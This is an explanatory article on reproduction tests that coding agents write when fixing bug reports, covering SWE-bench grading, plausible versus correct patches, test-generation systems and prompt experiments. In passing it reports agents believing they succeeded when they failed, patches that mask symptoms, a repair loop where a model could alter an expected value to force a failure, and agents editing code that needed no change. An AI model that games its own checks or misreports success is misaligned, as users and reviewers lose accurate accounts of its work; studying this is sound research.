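# Reproduction tests written by coding agents: whether they lead to correct patches, and how an agent's own checks mislead it

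## How a coding agent fixes a reported bug, and what its reproduction test is for

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (a software project's files) through repeated tool calls. To fix a bug that a user has reported, the agent often writes a reproduction test, a small program that makes the bug appear, before changing the project's code. It then edits the code until the test passes. The test gives the agent a target and a way to check its work. But the agent writes both the test and the fix, so if it misreads the bug report, both can contain the same mistake, and the test then passes even though the fix is wrong.

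### From issue to patch

The agent starts with an issue, which is a bug report in ordinary language, and a snapshot of the repository that still contains the bug. It has to produce a patch, a change to the source code that should fix the bug. It works much as a programmer at a terminal would, with a shell for running commands and some way of opening and editing files.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its 2024 agent a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The program around the model, called the scaffold, runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the next prompt. This repeats until the model stops or the text reaches the model's length limit. The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory. The trajectory in Anthropic's worked example had 12 steps, and some others had more than 100.

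Here is a small invented case. A web shop uses this function to decide how many pages of search results to offer:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

A customer opens an issue: "I get 20 results, 10 to a page, and the site offers me a third page with nothing on it." The issue names no file and no function. The agent searches the repository for code that deals with pages, finds `page_count`, and writes a file of its own, `reproduce.py`:

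```python
from shop.paging import page_count

assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
```

The word `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. The agent runs the file and gets the error, because `//` divides and rounds down, so the function returns 2 + 1 = 3. That failing run confirms that the agent has found the behaviour the customer complained about. It now changes the last line of the function so that it rounds up:

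```python
    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

For 20 results this gives 29 // 10, which is 2. The agent runs `reproduce.py` again, sees no error, and submits the patch.

The file is a test because its `assert` line makes it pass or fail. If it only printed the number of pages, it would be a reproduction script, and the agent would have to judge whether the 3, and later the 2, was correct.

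Real tasks follow the same pattern but are much larger. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 of them from public Python projects. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fix changed about 33 of those lines.

### The three jobs of a reproduction test

The reproduction test first makes the issue precise. The customer wrote about an empty page, while the test specifies a function, two inputs and an expected value. Bug reports often leave out details, as *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) points out, and many different patches can seem reasonable for the same report. The project's existing tests often don't help, because nobody has yet written one for a newly reported bug. Running the new test on the unchanged code also checks the agent's reading of the issue. If `reproduce.py` had run without an error, the agent would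 have had good reason to reread the report.

A reproduction also helps to locate the fault. When a program crashes, Python prints the chain of function calls that led to the crash, which often identifies the relevant file. When the program gives a wrong answer instead, comparing the failing run with a correct one can help. The agent in *XAgent* (2026) writes two scripts for later analysis to compare, one that triggers the bug and a nearly identical one that runs correctly. In the shop, `page_count(25, 10)` correctly returns 3 but `page_count(20, 10)` returns the wrong number, which suggests that the bug affects exact multiples of the page size.

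Vakhreev (2025), in *Refact.ai is now the #1 open-source AI Agent on SWE-bench*, describes an agent that runs its reproduction script under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program line by line. One of the agent's reports concerns Django, a web framework, where an empty entry in a list of template folders made the server reload its templates whenever any file changed. The debugger showed that Django turned the empty entry into the current working directory. The reload did not happen with the script's own working directory, only when the server was started from the machine's root folder, a condition the agent could find by running the code. The report also identified the function that should have dropped the empty entry.

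The test is weakest at its third job, checking the patch. The other two jobs depend on how the existing program behaves, which the agent can observe. Checking a patch requires deciding what the program *should* do, and running the program can't settle that. Testing researchers call this the test-oracle problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible sources of that decision in program repair: an existing assertion, a newly written test of the requirement, a reference implementation, or a human reviewer. An agent with a new bug report usually has only a newly written test, which it wrote itself.

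In the shop the agent chose the number 2, and the customer's complaint backs it up. But the test looks at one input, and several different patches get that input right:

| Version of `page_count` | 20 results | 25 results | 0 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent's patch, rounding up | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A patch that just deletes the `+ 1` | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rounding up, but never below one page | 2 | 3 | 1 |

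All three patches pass `reproduce.py`, but the one that deletes the `+ 1` leaves the shop worse off than before, since a customer with 25 results can no longer reach the last five. A second assertion, for 25 results, would catch this. The empty search in the last column is harder to test. The agent's patch changes its page count from one to zero, and whether that is right depends on the shop, which may use page one to display "nothing found". The correct count isn't given in the issue. If the agent adds an assertion for this case, it has to choose an expected value, and it could easily choose the one its own patch returns. More test inputs are of little use if the expected values come from the same mistaken reading. Wu and colleagues make this point about generated tests in general, which can cover more behaviour and still share the interpretation that produced the broken patch.

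A reproduction test can accept a wrong patch even when the bug is a crash, which everyone agrees should not happen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which the function `kernS` stops with an error when given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. An agent could reproduce this with a script that only makes the call. That script would run without error on any patch that removed the crash, including one that made `kernS` return a wrong expression. The test that SymPy's developers wrote compares the result with the correct expression.

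### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers need a way to evaluate an agent's patches that doesn't depend on the agent. SWE-bench uses the tests that each project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without the developers' fix, called the reference patch, and kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, which is a test that fails without the fix and passes with it.

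To grade the agent's patch, the benchmark's software applies it to the snapshot and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the reported problem is fixed. The regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it, check that the patch has broken nothing else; a typical task has about 50 of them. An issue counts as resolved if every test in both groups passes, and the agent's resolution rate is the share of issues it resolves. The agent receives the issue and the code but never sees these held-out tests.

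Some of the original tasks were unfair because their issues were too vague to act on or their tests demanded details no reader of the issue could have guessed. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people examining each, and in August 2024 released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, puts the remaining error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks that extend the design to other programming languages and longer tasks.

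The benchmark's fail-to-pass check closely resembles what the agent does with `reproduce.py`, except that the agent has no reference patch. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes on the *reference* patch. The agent can only establish that its test fails on the original code and passes on its own patch, which makes it only a candidate test. If the patch is wrong, a candidate test may pass because the test is wrong in the same way.

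### Passing and being correct

Researchers in program repair call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if the program then behaves as intended in every situation it has to handle. No finite set of tests can fully establish that a patch is correct. Even when an issue counts as resolved in SWE-bench, this strictly means only that its patch is plausible. If the shop's developers had written held-out tests for 20 and 25 results but none for an empty search, the benchmark would accept both patches that round up, although they handle an empty search differently and at most one of them can be correct.

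Still, held-out tests are a far better measure of success than the agent's own. Anthropic noted that its model, unable to see the grading tests, often "thinks" it has succeeded when it has failed. Some of those failures were patches that covered up the symptom when the code needed a deeper change. Anthropic considered other failures a little unfair, because the patch solved the problem but did not match the tests. The early agent described in *SWE-agent* (2024) shows a related pattern. In 52% of the 248 issues it left unresolved, its patch either implemented the wrong behaviour or was too specific to the case at hand. That figure is approximate, because GPT-4o classified the failures and agreed with the researchers on 87% of a hand-labelled sample.

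Ceka, Pujar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, compared five agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that success rates were lower on issues with more held-out fail-to-pass tests. They interpret this as a sign that extra tests let fewer plausible but wrong patches pass. Issues with more tests may also need bigger fixes, but the pattern held within each band of estimated difficulty, which is some evidence against this explanation.

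Researchers observed this gap in program repair well before language models. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg, a tool that altered programs until they passed their tests. They found correct patches for only 2 of 105 defects, where earlier work had reported 55 fixed. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave GenProg one set of tests and held back a second. The median patch that passed every test in the first set passed 75% of the second.

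### "Reproduce, fix, rerun" as a standard instruction

Agents write reproduction tests partly because their prompts tell them to. The list of tips in SWE-agent's 2024 prompt begins, "Always start by trying to replicate the bug that the issues discusses." It then tells the model to fix the bug and rerun the reproduction script to check that the bug is gone. The developers wrote these tips by hand after reading failed trajectories, to prevent the mistakes they saw. They judged from further reading that the advice helped.

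The prompt includes a demonstration of a finished task, with an example of this check in its last few steps. The model reruns `reproduce.py`, sees that the output has changed from 344 to 345, takes this as a sign that a rounding bug is fixed, deletes the script and submits.

Anthropic's prompt from later that year, which *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reproduces, turns the tip into five steps. The model should explore the repository, write and run a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, rerun the script, and think about edge cases. OpenHands, a widely studied open-source agent, adopted the prompt unchanged. The fourth step reads "Rerun your reproduce script and confirm that the error is fixed!", and the same sentence appears in a prompt published with the benchmark *ChainSWE* (2026).

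Refact.ai instructs its agent to follow the order "explore -> reproduce -> solve -> check", write a script that covers as many corner cases as possible, and run the project's existing tests as well. Ceka and colleagues compared five agents and found that the workflows of all five included locating the bug, reproduction testing, and writing the patch.

These prompts differ in how much they rely on the agent's own script. One prompt in *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), written for agents that already know which lines to edit, tells the agent to skip the project's regression tests for lack of time and to submit as soon as its reproduction script passes.

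## Writing a reproduction test and checking that it shows the right bug

If an agent submits its patch as soon as its own script passes, the script needs to have reproduced the reported bug before the patch. A failing run doesn't guarantee that it did, since a test can also fail on the original code from a wrong import, a missing setting or a wrong expected value. Even a perfect fix won't make such a test pass, and an agent that trusts it may change code that was working. Since 2024, much of the research on generating reproduction tests has focused on making them fail because of the reported bug.

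### From the issue to a failing test

The agent first works out from the issue what the program should do, which some reporters state plainly and others don't know. One user of jackson-core, a Java library for processing JSON data, noticed that a method returned `null` for an empty text and later an empty array for the same text, and wasn't sure which was right. Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, print two tests for this issue. The developers' test requires an array of length zero both times, while a language model's test requires both calls to return the same array object. Both tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, but the language model's test would reject a fix that created a new empty array on each call.

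Next the agent looks for the code involved and a place to put the test. An existing test file for the same code helps because it shows how the project sets up its tests. In Django, for instance, a test that defines its own database model (a class that describes a table) must configure the framework's settings and assign the model to an app before it can run.

The agent then writes the test, runs it on the original code and reads the error. In the web shop from the previous section, `page_count(20, 10)` returned 3 when it should have returned 2. Here are four tests that an agent might write for that issue:

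| Test | On the original code | After a correct fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports `page_count` from `shop.pages`, which doesn't exist | Import error | Import error |
| `page_count("20", 10) == 2`, with text in place of a number | Type error | Type error |
| `page_count(20, 10) == 1` | Assertion fails: the function returns 3 | Assertion fails: the function returns 2 |
| `page_count(20, 10) == 2` | Assertion fails: the function returns 3 | Passes |

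All four fail on the original code, but only the last is fail-to-pass.

### What the agent can check without the reference patch

The import error and the type error are easy to dismiss because the customer complained about an empty page, not a crash. The test that expects 1 is harder to reject because, like the good test, it runs properly, reaches the right function and fails at its assertion. Nothing in the program's behaviour shows that 1 is the wrong number, so the agent has to work out from the issue that 20 results, at 10 to a page, fill two pages.

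The agent can therefore confirm that a test runs, that it fails, and that the error resembles the one in the report. It can't confirm that the test will pass once somebody has fixed the bug. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, split the available check into three comparisons, which their system gives to a language model:

- The test against the issue: does it exercise the same function under the same conditions, with the right assertion?
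- The failure against the test: did the test's own logic produce it, or did a syntax error or a missing package?
- The failure against the issue: is it the same exception, message or wrong result?

The shop test that expects 1 would probably survive the last two comparisons. Only a careful reading of the issue can catch it.

Language models judge reasonably well whether a test fails for the reason given in the issue, but they make many errors in both directions. In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make this judgement. It approved 176 generated tests, 49 of which were not fail-to-pass. It also rejected 128 of 449 fail-to-pass tests written by the projects' developers.

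Researchers measure these systems mainly on SWT-bench, which adapts SWE-bench to ask for a test instead of a patch. The system writes the test from the issue and the original code, and the benchmark then runs it with and without the reference patch. The Verified set contains 433 tasks whose issues people have checked for clarity, while the 276 tasks in the Lite set passed only automatic filters.

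*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 tests that failed on the Verified set. GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two small OpenAI models used, wrote 227 of them. Of these, 121 had a mechanical fault, such as a broken environment or a wrong library call, 91 had the wrong input, logic or assertion, and 15 were based on a misreading of what the issue required. Mechanical faults were a far bigger problem for the older model, GPT-4o-mini. When it worked inside OpenHands, 81 of its 196 tests ended in an environment error.

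Much of this is encouraging, since a mechanical fault usually shows when the test runs on the original code. But the boundary between the categories isn't sharp. Filippelli and colleagues classify one SymPy test as a wrong library call because it didn't account for a method returning `None`, though another researcher might classify it as a wrong expectation.

### Rewriting the test after each run

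When a test fails for the wrong reason, the most direct response is to show the model the error and have it try again. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this loop. The system first prompts a model to suggest several possible causes of the bug, write short testing guidelines for the project, and pick out related files. The model then writes a separate test for each suggested cause. A linter, which inspects code without running it, checks for obvious mistakes.

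The system runs each test in an isolated copy of the project. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the test passes, the model has to change it so that it fails because of the issue.
- If the test crashes, the model decides whether the crash is the reported bug. If it is, the loop ends. If not, the model repairs the test, with the help of a search for missing imports.
- If an assertion fails, the model decides whether that failure matches the issue, and either accepts the test or rewrites it.

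The loop runs for up to 20 rounds. If several tests survive, the model ranks them and the system submits one.

Nashid and colleagues follow one Django issue through the loop. In the issue, a subclass added a choice to a field, but Django didn't return the label for that choice. The first test crashed before it could check the label, because its Django model class didn't belong to any installed app. After reading the error, the language model added an app label. On the second run, the assertion failed because Django didn't return the new choice's label, and the language model accepted this failure as the reported bug.

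The instruction to turn a passing test into a failing one is risky. Suppose the shop's agent had written `assert page_count(25, 10) == 3`. This test correctly passes because the bug doesn't affect 25 results. The model should try another input, but it could also get a failure by changing the 3 to a 2, which would make the test wrong. The system then relies on the model to judge whether the failure matches the issue.

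In one case from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the model wrongly accepted a failing assertion as a direct match for the issue. The assertion still failed after the developers' fix. Issue2Test with GPT-4o-mini produced a fail-to-pass test for 84 of the 276 issues in SWT-bench Lite (30.4%). Its main obstacle was tests that crashed or didn't compile.

### Choosing among ten tests with trial patches

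A system can also write many tests and then choose between them. Ten tests drawn from the same prompt are of limited use, because anything misleading in the prompt can affect them all. Ahmed and colleagues therefore vary the prompt in their system, e-Otter++. Five of its ten prompts differ in how much of the relevant code they include. Each of the other five contains a different version of the issue: one in a standard format, one in simpler words, one without its code, one with a first attempt at a test, and one with a first attempt at a patch.

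Leaving out the reporter's code can help. One SymPy issue included a snippet that used NumPy, a numerical library that the project didn't install, so a test modelled on the snippet couldn't run. The ten varied prompts were also more likely to produce at least one good test than ten samples at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

Each of the ten tests then goes through a repair loop much like the one in Issue2Test. When the model decides that a test fails for the wrong reason, it must also name the faulty line, the relevant passage of the issue and any functions it wants to read. In one case, GPT-4o had written `ascii.write()` although the issue contained the correct call, `tbl.write()`.

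To choose the final test, e-Otter++ uses five trial patches from Agentless, an existing repair system, in place of the missing reference patch. The selector runs all ten tests on the original code and on five patched copies, and keeps those that fail on the original and pass on at least one copy. Of these, it prefers tests that failed an assertion over tests that crashed. It breaks any remaining tie by coverage, the share of the patches' changed lines that a test runs.

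Running the test on trial patches can catch a wrong expected value, which a run on the original code can't. Every patch in the shop example, even the one that harmed other searches, returned 2 for 20 results, so a selector that ran the tests on those patches would drop the test that expects 1. But it would keep a wrong test if one of the trial patches contained the same mistake.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, e-Otter++ reached a fail-to-pass rate of 63.0% on TDD-Bench Verified. This set of 449 tasks comes from SWE-bench Verified, as does SWT-bench Verified. The rate was 47.4% when e-Otter++ had no trial patches and chose the test by coverage alone. At least one of the ten tests was good for 71.7% of the issues, so the selector picked a good test in most cases where there was one.

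### Writing a passing test and inverting it

Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *AssertFlip*, start from the observation that a test can fail for many reasons, whereas a pass shows that the imports, setup and calls work. Their system first has the model write a test that passes *because* the bug is present. In the shop this would be:

```python
assert page_count(20, 10) == 3
```

If this draft crashes, the model repairs it, in up to ten rounds. Once it passes, the model changes as little as possible to make it describe the correct behaviour:

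```python
assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
```

The system runs the inverted test and asks the model, in a separate prompt, whether the failure is the one described in the issue. If the model answers no, it must drop its plan and form a new one, up to ten times.

With GPT-4o, AssertFlip produced fail-to-pass tests for 189 of the 433 issues in SWT-bench Verified, or 43.6%. Khatib and colleagues also tested a nearly identical version that asked for failing tests directly, and it produced them for 105 issues, or 24.2%. This is good evidence that the order matters, at least for GPT-4o. Removing the final judgement had a smaller effect, lowering the rate to 38.5%.

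AssertFlip also submits nothing when it can't produce a test it accepts. It submitted 326 tests, and 58% of them were right. This may be more useful to an agent than a larger set with more wrong tests.

The expected value in the inverted assertion, the 2 that replaces the 3, still comes from the model's reading of the issue. The failures that Filippelli and colleagues classified are consistent with this. With GPT-5-mini, environment errors affected 1.9% of AssertFlip's tests and 7.3% of those from OpenHands, which writes failing tests directly. The difference in wrong assertions was smaller, 3.0% against 5.4%.

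### How often the test is right

An early measurement used a looser standard than these benchmarks. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a plain repair system, RepoFixer, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran it on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and saved the last reproduction script from each attempt. They ran each script before and after applying the reference patch, and the output changed for 384 of the 500 scripts (76.8%).

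The share was 80.4% where the issue contained complete, runnable code, 79.9% where the code was partial, 70.1% where the reporter described the steps only in words, and 64% where the issue gave too little information to reproduce the bug. Another language model had sorted the issues into these groups, and the last group contained only 50 issues.

A change in output shows that the patch affects a script, but not that the script reproduces the bug. Suppose a script for the shop prints the page count and then checks that it equals 1. It prints 3 before the fix and 2 afterwards, so its output changes even though its check fails both times. A script that prints the time would change its output on every run. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 384 scripts may not trigger the bug at all. Their standard does suit scripts that only print something.

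Rates from the same period are much lower under the stricter standard. OpenHands, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a fail-to-pass rate of 27.7% on SWT-bench Verified. The agents, instructions and issues weren't identical, but a gap of almost 50 points suggests that many scripts whose output changes would not count as fail-to-pass tests.

Rates have risen quickly since then:

| Published | System | Model | Benchmark | Fail-to-pass rate | Source |
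| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWT-bench Verified | 27.7% | Khatib and colleagues |
| 2025 | Issue2Test | GPT-4o-mini | SWT-bench Lite | 30.4% | Nashid and colleagues |
| 2025 | AssertFlip | GPT-4o | SWT-bench Verified | 43.6% | Khatib and colleagues |
| 2026 | e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TDD-Bench Verified | 63.0% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| 2026 | OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | SWT-bench Verified | 62.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
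| 2026 | ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | SWT-bench Verified | 70.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

OpenHands rose from 27.7% to 62.4%, probably mostly because it used a newer model. ReProAgent scores nearly eight points higher with the same model. It locates the bug, traces how the bug arises, plans the assertion, and then writes and reviews the test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the last stage's reruns and review, its rate with another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 60.1% to 22.9%. They removed the rewriting and the three comparisons together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

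ReProAgent's 70.3% may not be the highest rate so far. Filippelli and colleagues mention a leaderboard position for OpenHands, at 62.4%, that puts it behind at least three other entries. The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But these systems were working only on the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that repair agents usually treat the test as a by-product, so an agent that writes one while working on a patch may do worse.

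Success rates vary widely between projects. ReProAgent succeeded on 22 of 24 issues from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but on only 6 of 28 from Sphinx. Khatib and colleagues found that their system had to start over more often on Django and Sphinx, which both need unusual test setups.

It's less clear how much finding the faulty code helps. ReProAgent succeeded on 85.3% of the issues where it located the bug correctly and on 60.8% of the others, but issues with an easy-to-find bug may also be easier to test. When Khatib and colleagues gave AssertFlip the exact location, it solved 189 issues, the same number as without it, though not the same ones.

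### Java, private code and vague issues

Nearly all of this work uses popular Python projects, which the models have probably seen in training. Ahmed and Shinnar adapted e-Otter++ to Java and tested it on 250 issues from public projects, a set they call TDD-Bench-Java. In May 2026 they reported fail-to-pass rates of 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2.

These newer models scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in Python, but the system had changed too. The Java version writes six tests instead of ten, and a model picks the final one without trial patches. With each model, none of the six tests was fail-to-pass for 113 of the 250 issues, so even a perfect choice among the six would have given only 54.8%. Rewording the issue and trying again evidently stops helping at some point.

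Java also has to compile a test before running it. If a test calls a method that only the fix will introduce, the build fails. Ahmed and Shinnar count this as a failing test, because the equivalent Python test would crash when it ran. The test can be fail-to-pass only if the model has guessed the new method's name.

Such guesses rarely succeed on private code. The same researchers collected 150 issues from an internal IBM project, and a simpler version of the system, with a single test per issue, produced a fail-to-pass test for just 6 of them, or 4%. The issues averaged 94 words, and 84% requested new features, often with new classes that the issue didn't name. When the researchers added the names of the new classes and functions, the system succeeded on 30 issues, or 20%. A model had taken those names from the finished patch, so this result shows what a well-informed colleague could contribute,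 not what the system could do alone. With the names supplied, the system succeeded on 11 of the 24 bug reports, about the same rate as on public bugs.

Clearer issues seem to help in public projects as well. AssertFlip succeeded on 45.5% of the SWT-bench Lite issues that also appear in the Verified set, and on 31.4% of the rest. Khatib and colleagues attribute the gap to less clear descriptions in the second group, but those issues may also have been harder in other ways.

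Filippelli and colleagues took 11 issues on which AssertFlip had failed and added a sentence to each about what the test had got wrong, such as a reminder to cover every file format the program might return. Seven of the new tests were correct, including all three where the original fault was a wrong assertion. Only two of the six tests with wrong library calls improved. The researchers wrote these hints after seeing the failures, which an agent working on a new issue can't do.

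## Whether to ask the agent for a test, and whether before or after the patch

Writing a reproduction test takes an agent extra steps, and many of the tests come out wrong. The person writing the agent's prompt therefore has to decide whether to ask for a test and, if so, whether the agent should write it before or after the patch. In experiments so far, neither choice has clearly changed the number of issues solved. But asking for tests can greatly change how much text a model reads. One model read about half as much per issue when its prompt told it not to write any tests.

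### How often agents write tests when they can choose

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. All six worked in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt includes the tip "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust" and otherwise leaves testing to the model. The researchers searched each trajectory for new Python files named as tests, such as `test_paging.py`.

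| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 of the 500 issues, yet its resolution rate was within three percentage points of the best model's. The three models that most often wrote test files resolved the fewest issues.

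Most of these files print more than they check. Across the five models other than GPT-5.2, they contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints per assertion. In the web shop example, a print would be `print(page_count(20, 10))`, which shows the agent a number but can't fail. Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints showed a concrete value, such as a function's result or an object's field, while the rest reported errors or summaries such as the length of a list. More than half of each model's assertions required an exact value.

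Agents seem to use many of their tests to find out what the code does, much as a programmer adds a print statement while debugging. Chen and colleagues didn't trace whether a printed value changed the agent's next edit.

### Why recorded trajectories can't settle the question

Comparing successful trajectories with failed ones can give a misleading picture of the value of testing. In the same data, when agents had written test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on the issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on the issues they solved. Running tests is unlikely to have caused the failures. Harder issues probably lead to more attempts, more test runs and more failures. Comparing the models in the table above has a similar problem, since GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking differ in much more than their testing habits.

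Other trajectory studies suggest the opposite. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five agents in which writing tests early correlated strongly with success. It also warns that several such studies ran different agents on different models, so the effect of the workflow can't be separated from that of the model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that agents succeed more often if they read the code before editing it and put more effort into validation. But each agent used much the same strategy on every task, so the agents that worked this way may have succeeded because they were more capable. The correlation between trajectory length and success also changed direction depending on whether the analysis controlled for the agent or for task difficulty.

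To find the effect of testing, researchers have to run experiments that change only the testing. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), another trajectory study, does not explain why particular attempts fail and calls for such experiments.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which trying to reproduce the bug first accompanied success but did not cause it. The experiment used 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified with the reference patch already applied, so the agent's correct response was to leave the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this for 65.0% of the issues. It tried to reproduce the bug first in 49.2% of these successful runs and in 30.0% of the runs where it made a needless change.

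When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 did so before editing in 70.0% of trajectories, up from 42.5%. The share in which it left the code alone barely changed, from 65.0% to 65.5%. For GPT-5.4 mini, that share fell from 60.5% to 47.5%.

The trajectories suggest why. Under the new instruction, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in 79.5% of cases that the bug was already gone, but it often edited the code anyway. Adding a sentence that told the agent, if the bug was absent, to report that and change nothing raised the shares to 80.5% and 88.5%. But when Gloaguen and colleagues started the agents from a faulty, partial fix, the added sentence made both models wrongly leave the code alone more often.

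### What happened when researchers changed the prompt

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on ordinary repairs, in which they gave four of their six models a revised prompt and reran each on all 500 issues. They required GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the fewest test files, to write at least one. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the tip about edge cases and told the models not to create new test files or scripts.

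The models mostly complied. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 466 issues where it had written none before. Gemini did so on 184 and had already written them on most of the others. Kimi stopped writing them on 340 issues and DeepSeek on 373.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Gained | Lost | Input tokens per issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
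| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues with each prompt, but not the same 359. It solved 332 with both prompts and failed 114 with both. Of the other 54, it solved 27 only with the old prompt and 27 only with the new one.

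The researchers tested these changes with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The test excludes the 446 issues whose outcome stayed the same, because they don't favour either prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 54 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. There were 27 gains and 27 losses, so the result gives no reason to prefer either prompt.

Kimi's result is less even, with 43 gains and 56 losses. If the 99 changes were coin tosses, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about 23% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would have had to be about 39 to 60, a net loss of 21 issues. The researchers also corrected for testing four models, which makes the threshold stricter. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

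Token use changed much more clearly. Longer attempts use disproportionately more input tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads, because the prompt grows with every step. Kimi's average per issue fell from 47 model calls to 30, and from about 668,000 input tokens to 341,000. DeepSeek's input fell from about 637,000 tokens to 428,000. GPT-5.2, now writing tests, produced 19.8% more output and solved the same number of issues. Gemini's token use didn't change significantly, perhaps because it already wrote tests on most issues.

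### What the unchanged totals leave open

These results don't rule out that the tests helped. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved fewer issues when they stopped writing tests, which is consistent with a small benefit. Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests could have helped it solve as many as 32 of the 500 issues. DeepSeek's interval runs from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 2.2. GPT-5.2's is narrower, at 2.8 points in either direction.

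The researchers ran each model only once per prompt. Language models vary from run to run, so repeating the same prompt would also have gained some issues and lost others, though how many is unknown. As a rough indication, 16% of outcomes changed on the 148 issues where Kimi wrote test files under both prompts, compared with 21% on the 340 issues where it stopped writing them. Much of the change therefore probably had little to do with tests.

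On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed, a net loss of 21, compared with 9 across all issues. The larger loss doesn't show that dropping the tests did harm, because these issues are not a fair sample. DeepSeek's first run had written test files more often on the issues it solved than on those it failed (92.3% against 82.5%), so the group started with more than its share of successes. Some of those were probably lucky and would have been lost in a second run under any prompt. Several runs per prompt would separate luck from a real effect.

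It's also unclear how much testing the experiment prevented. It identified test files by name, so it would have missed `reproduce.py`, the file the agent in the web shop wrote. An agent can also test code without saving a file, by running a few lines of Python at the command line or the project's existing tests. GPT-5.2's 2.4% therefore shows that it rarely saves files with test-like names, but it may well check its patches in other ways. The experiment compared runs with more new test files to runs with fewer, and the agents could still test their code in both.

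Chen and colleagues also didn't separate reproduction tests from other kinds. In successful attempts with test files, the first test file appeared on average 41% of the way through and the last at 78%. Some probably reproduced the bug, while others probably checked the finished patch. The original and repeated runs also differed in small technical ways, such as the version of the scaffold and the service that supplied the model. For these reasons, the researchers don't attribute the differences in results solely to the prompts.

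Still, a large benefit would probably have shown up, at least for GPT-5.2. Anyone using that model in a similar scaffold has little reason to require a new test file if they only want a higher resolution rate. Without test files, Kimi used half as much input but solved 13 fewer issues, and whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how much an unsolved issue matters to the user.

### Test first, test last or free order

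Programmers have long disagreed about the order too. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, then writes code until it passes. Supporters argue that writing the test forces the programmer to understand the problem first. In practice, most programmers write tests afterwards, when they can use the finished code as a guide.
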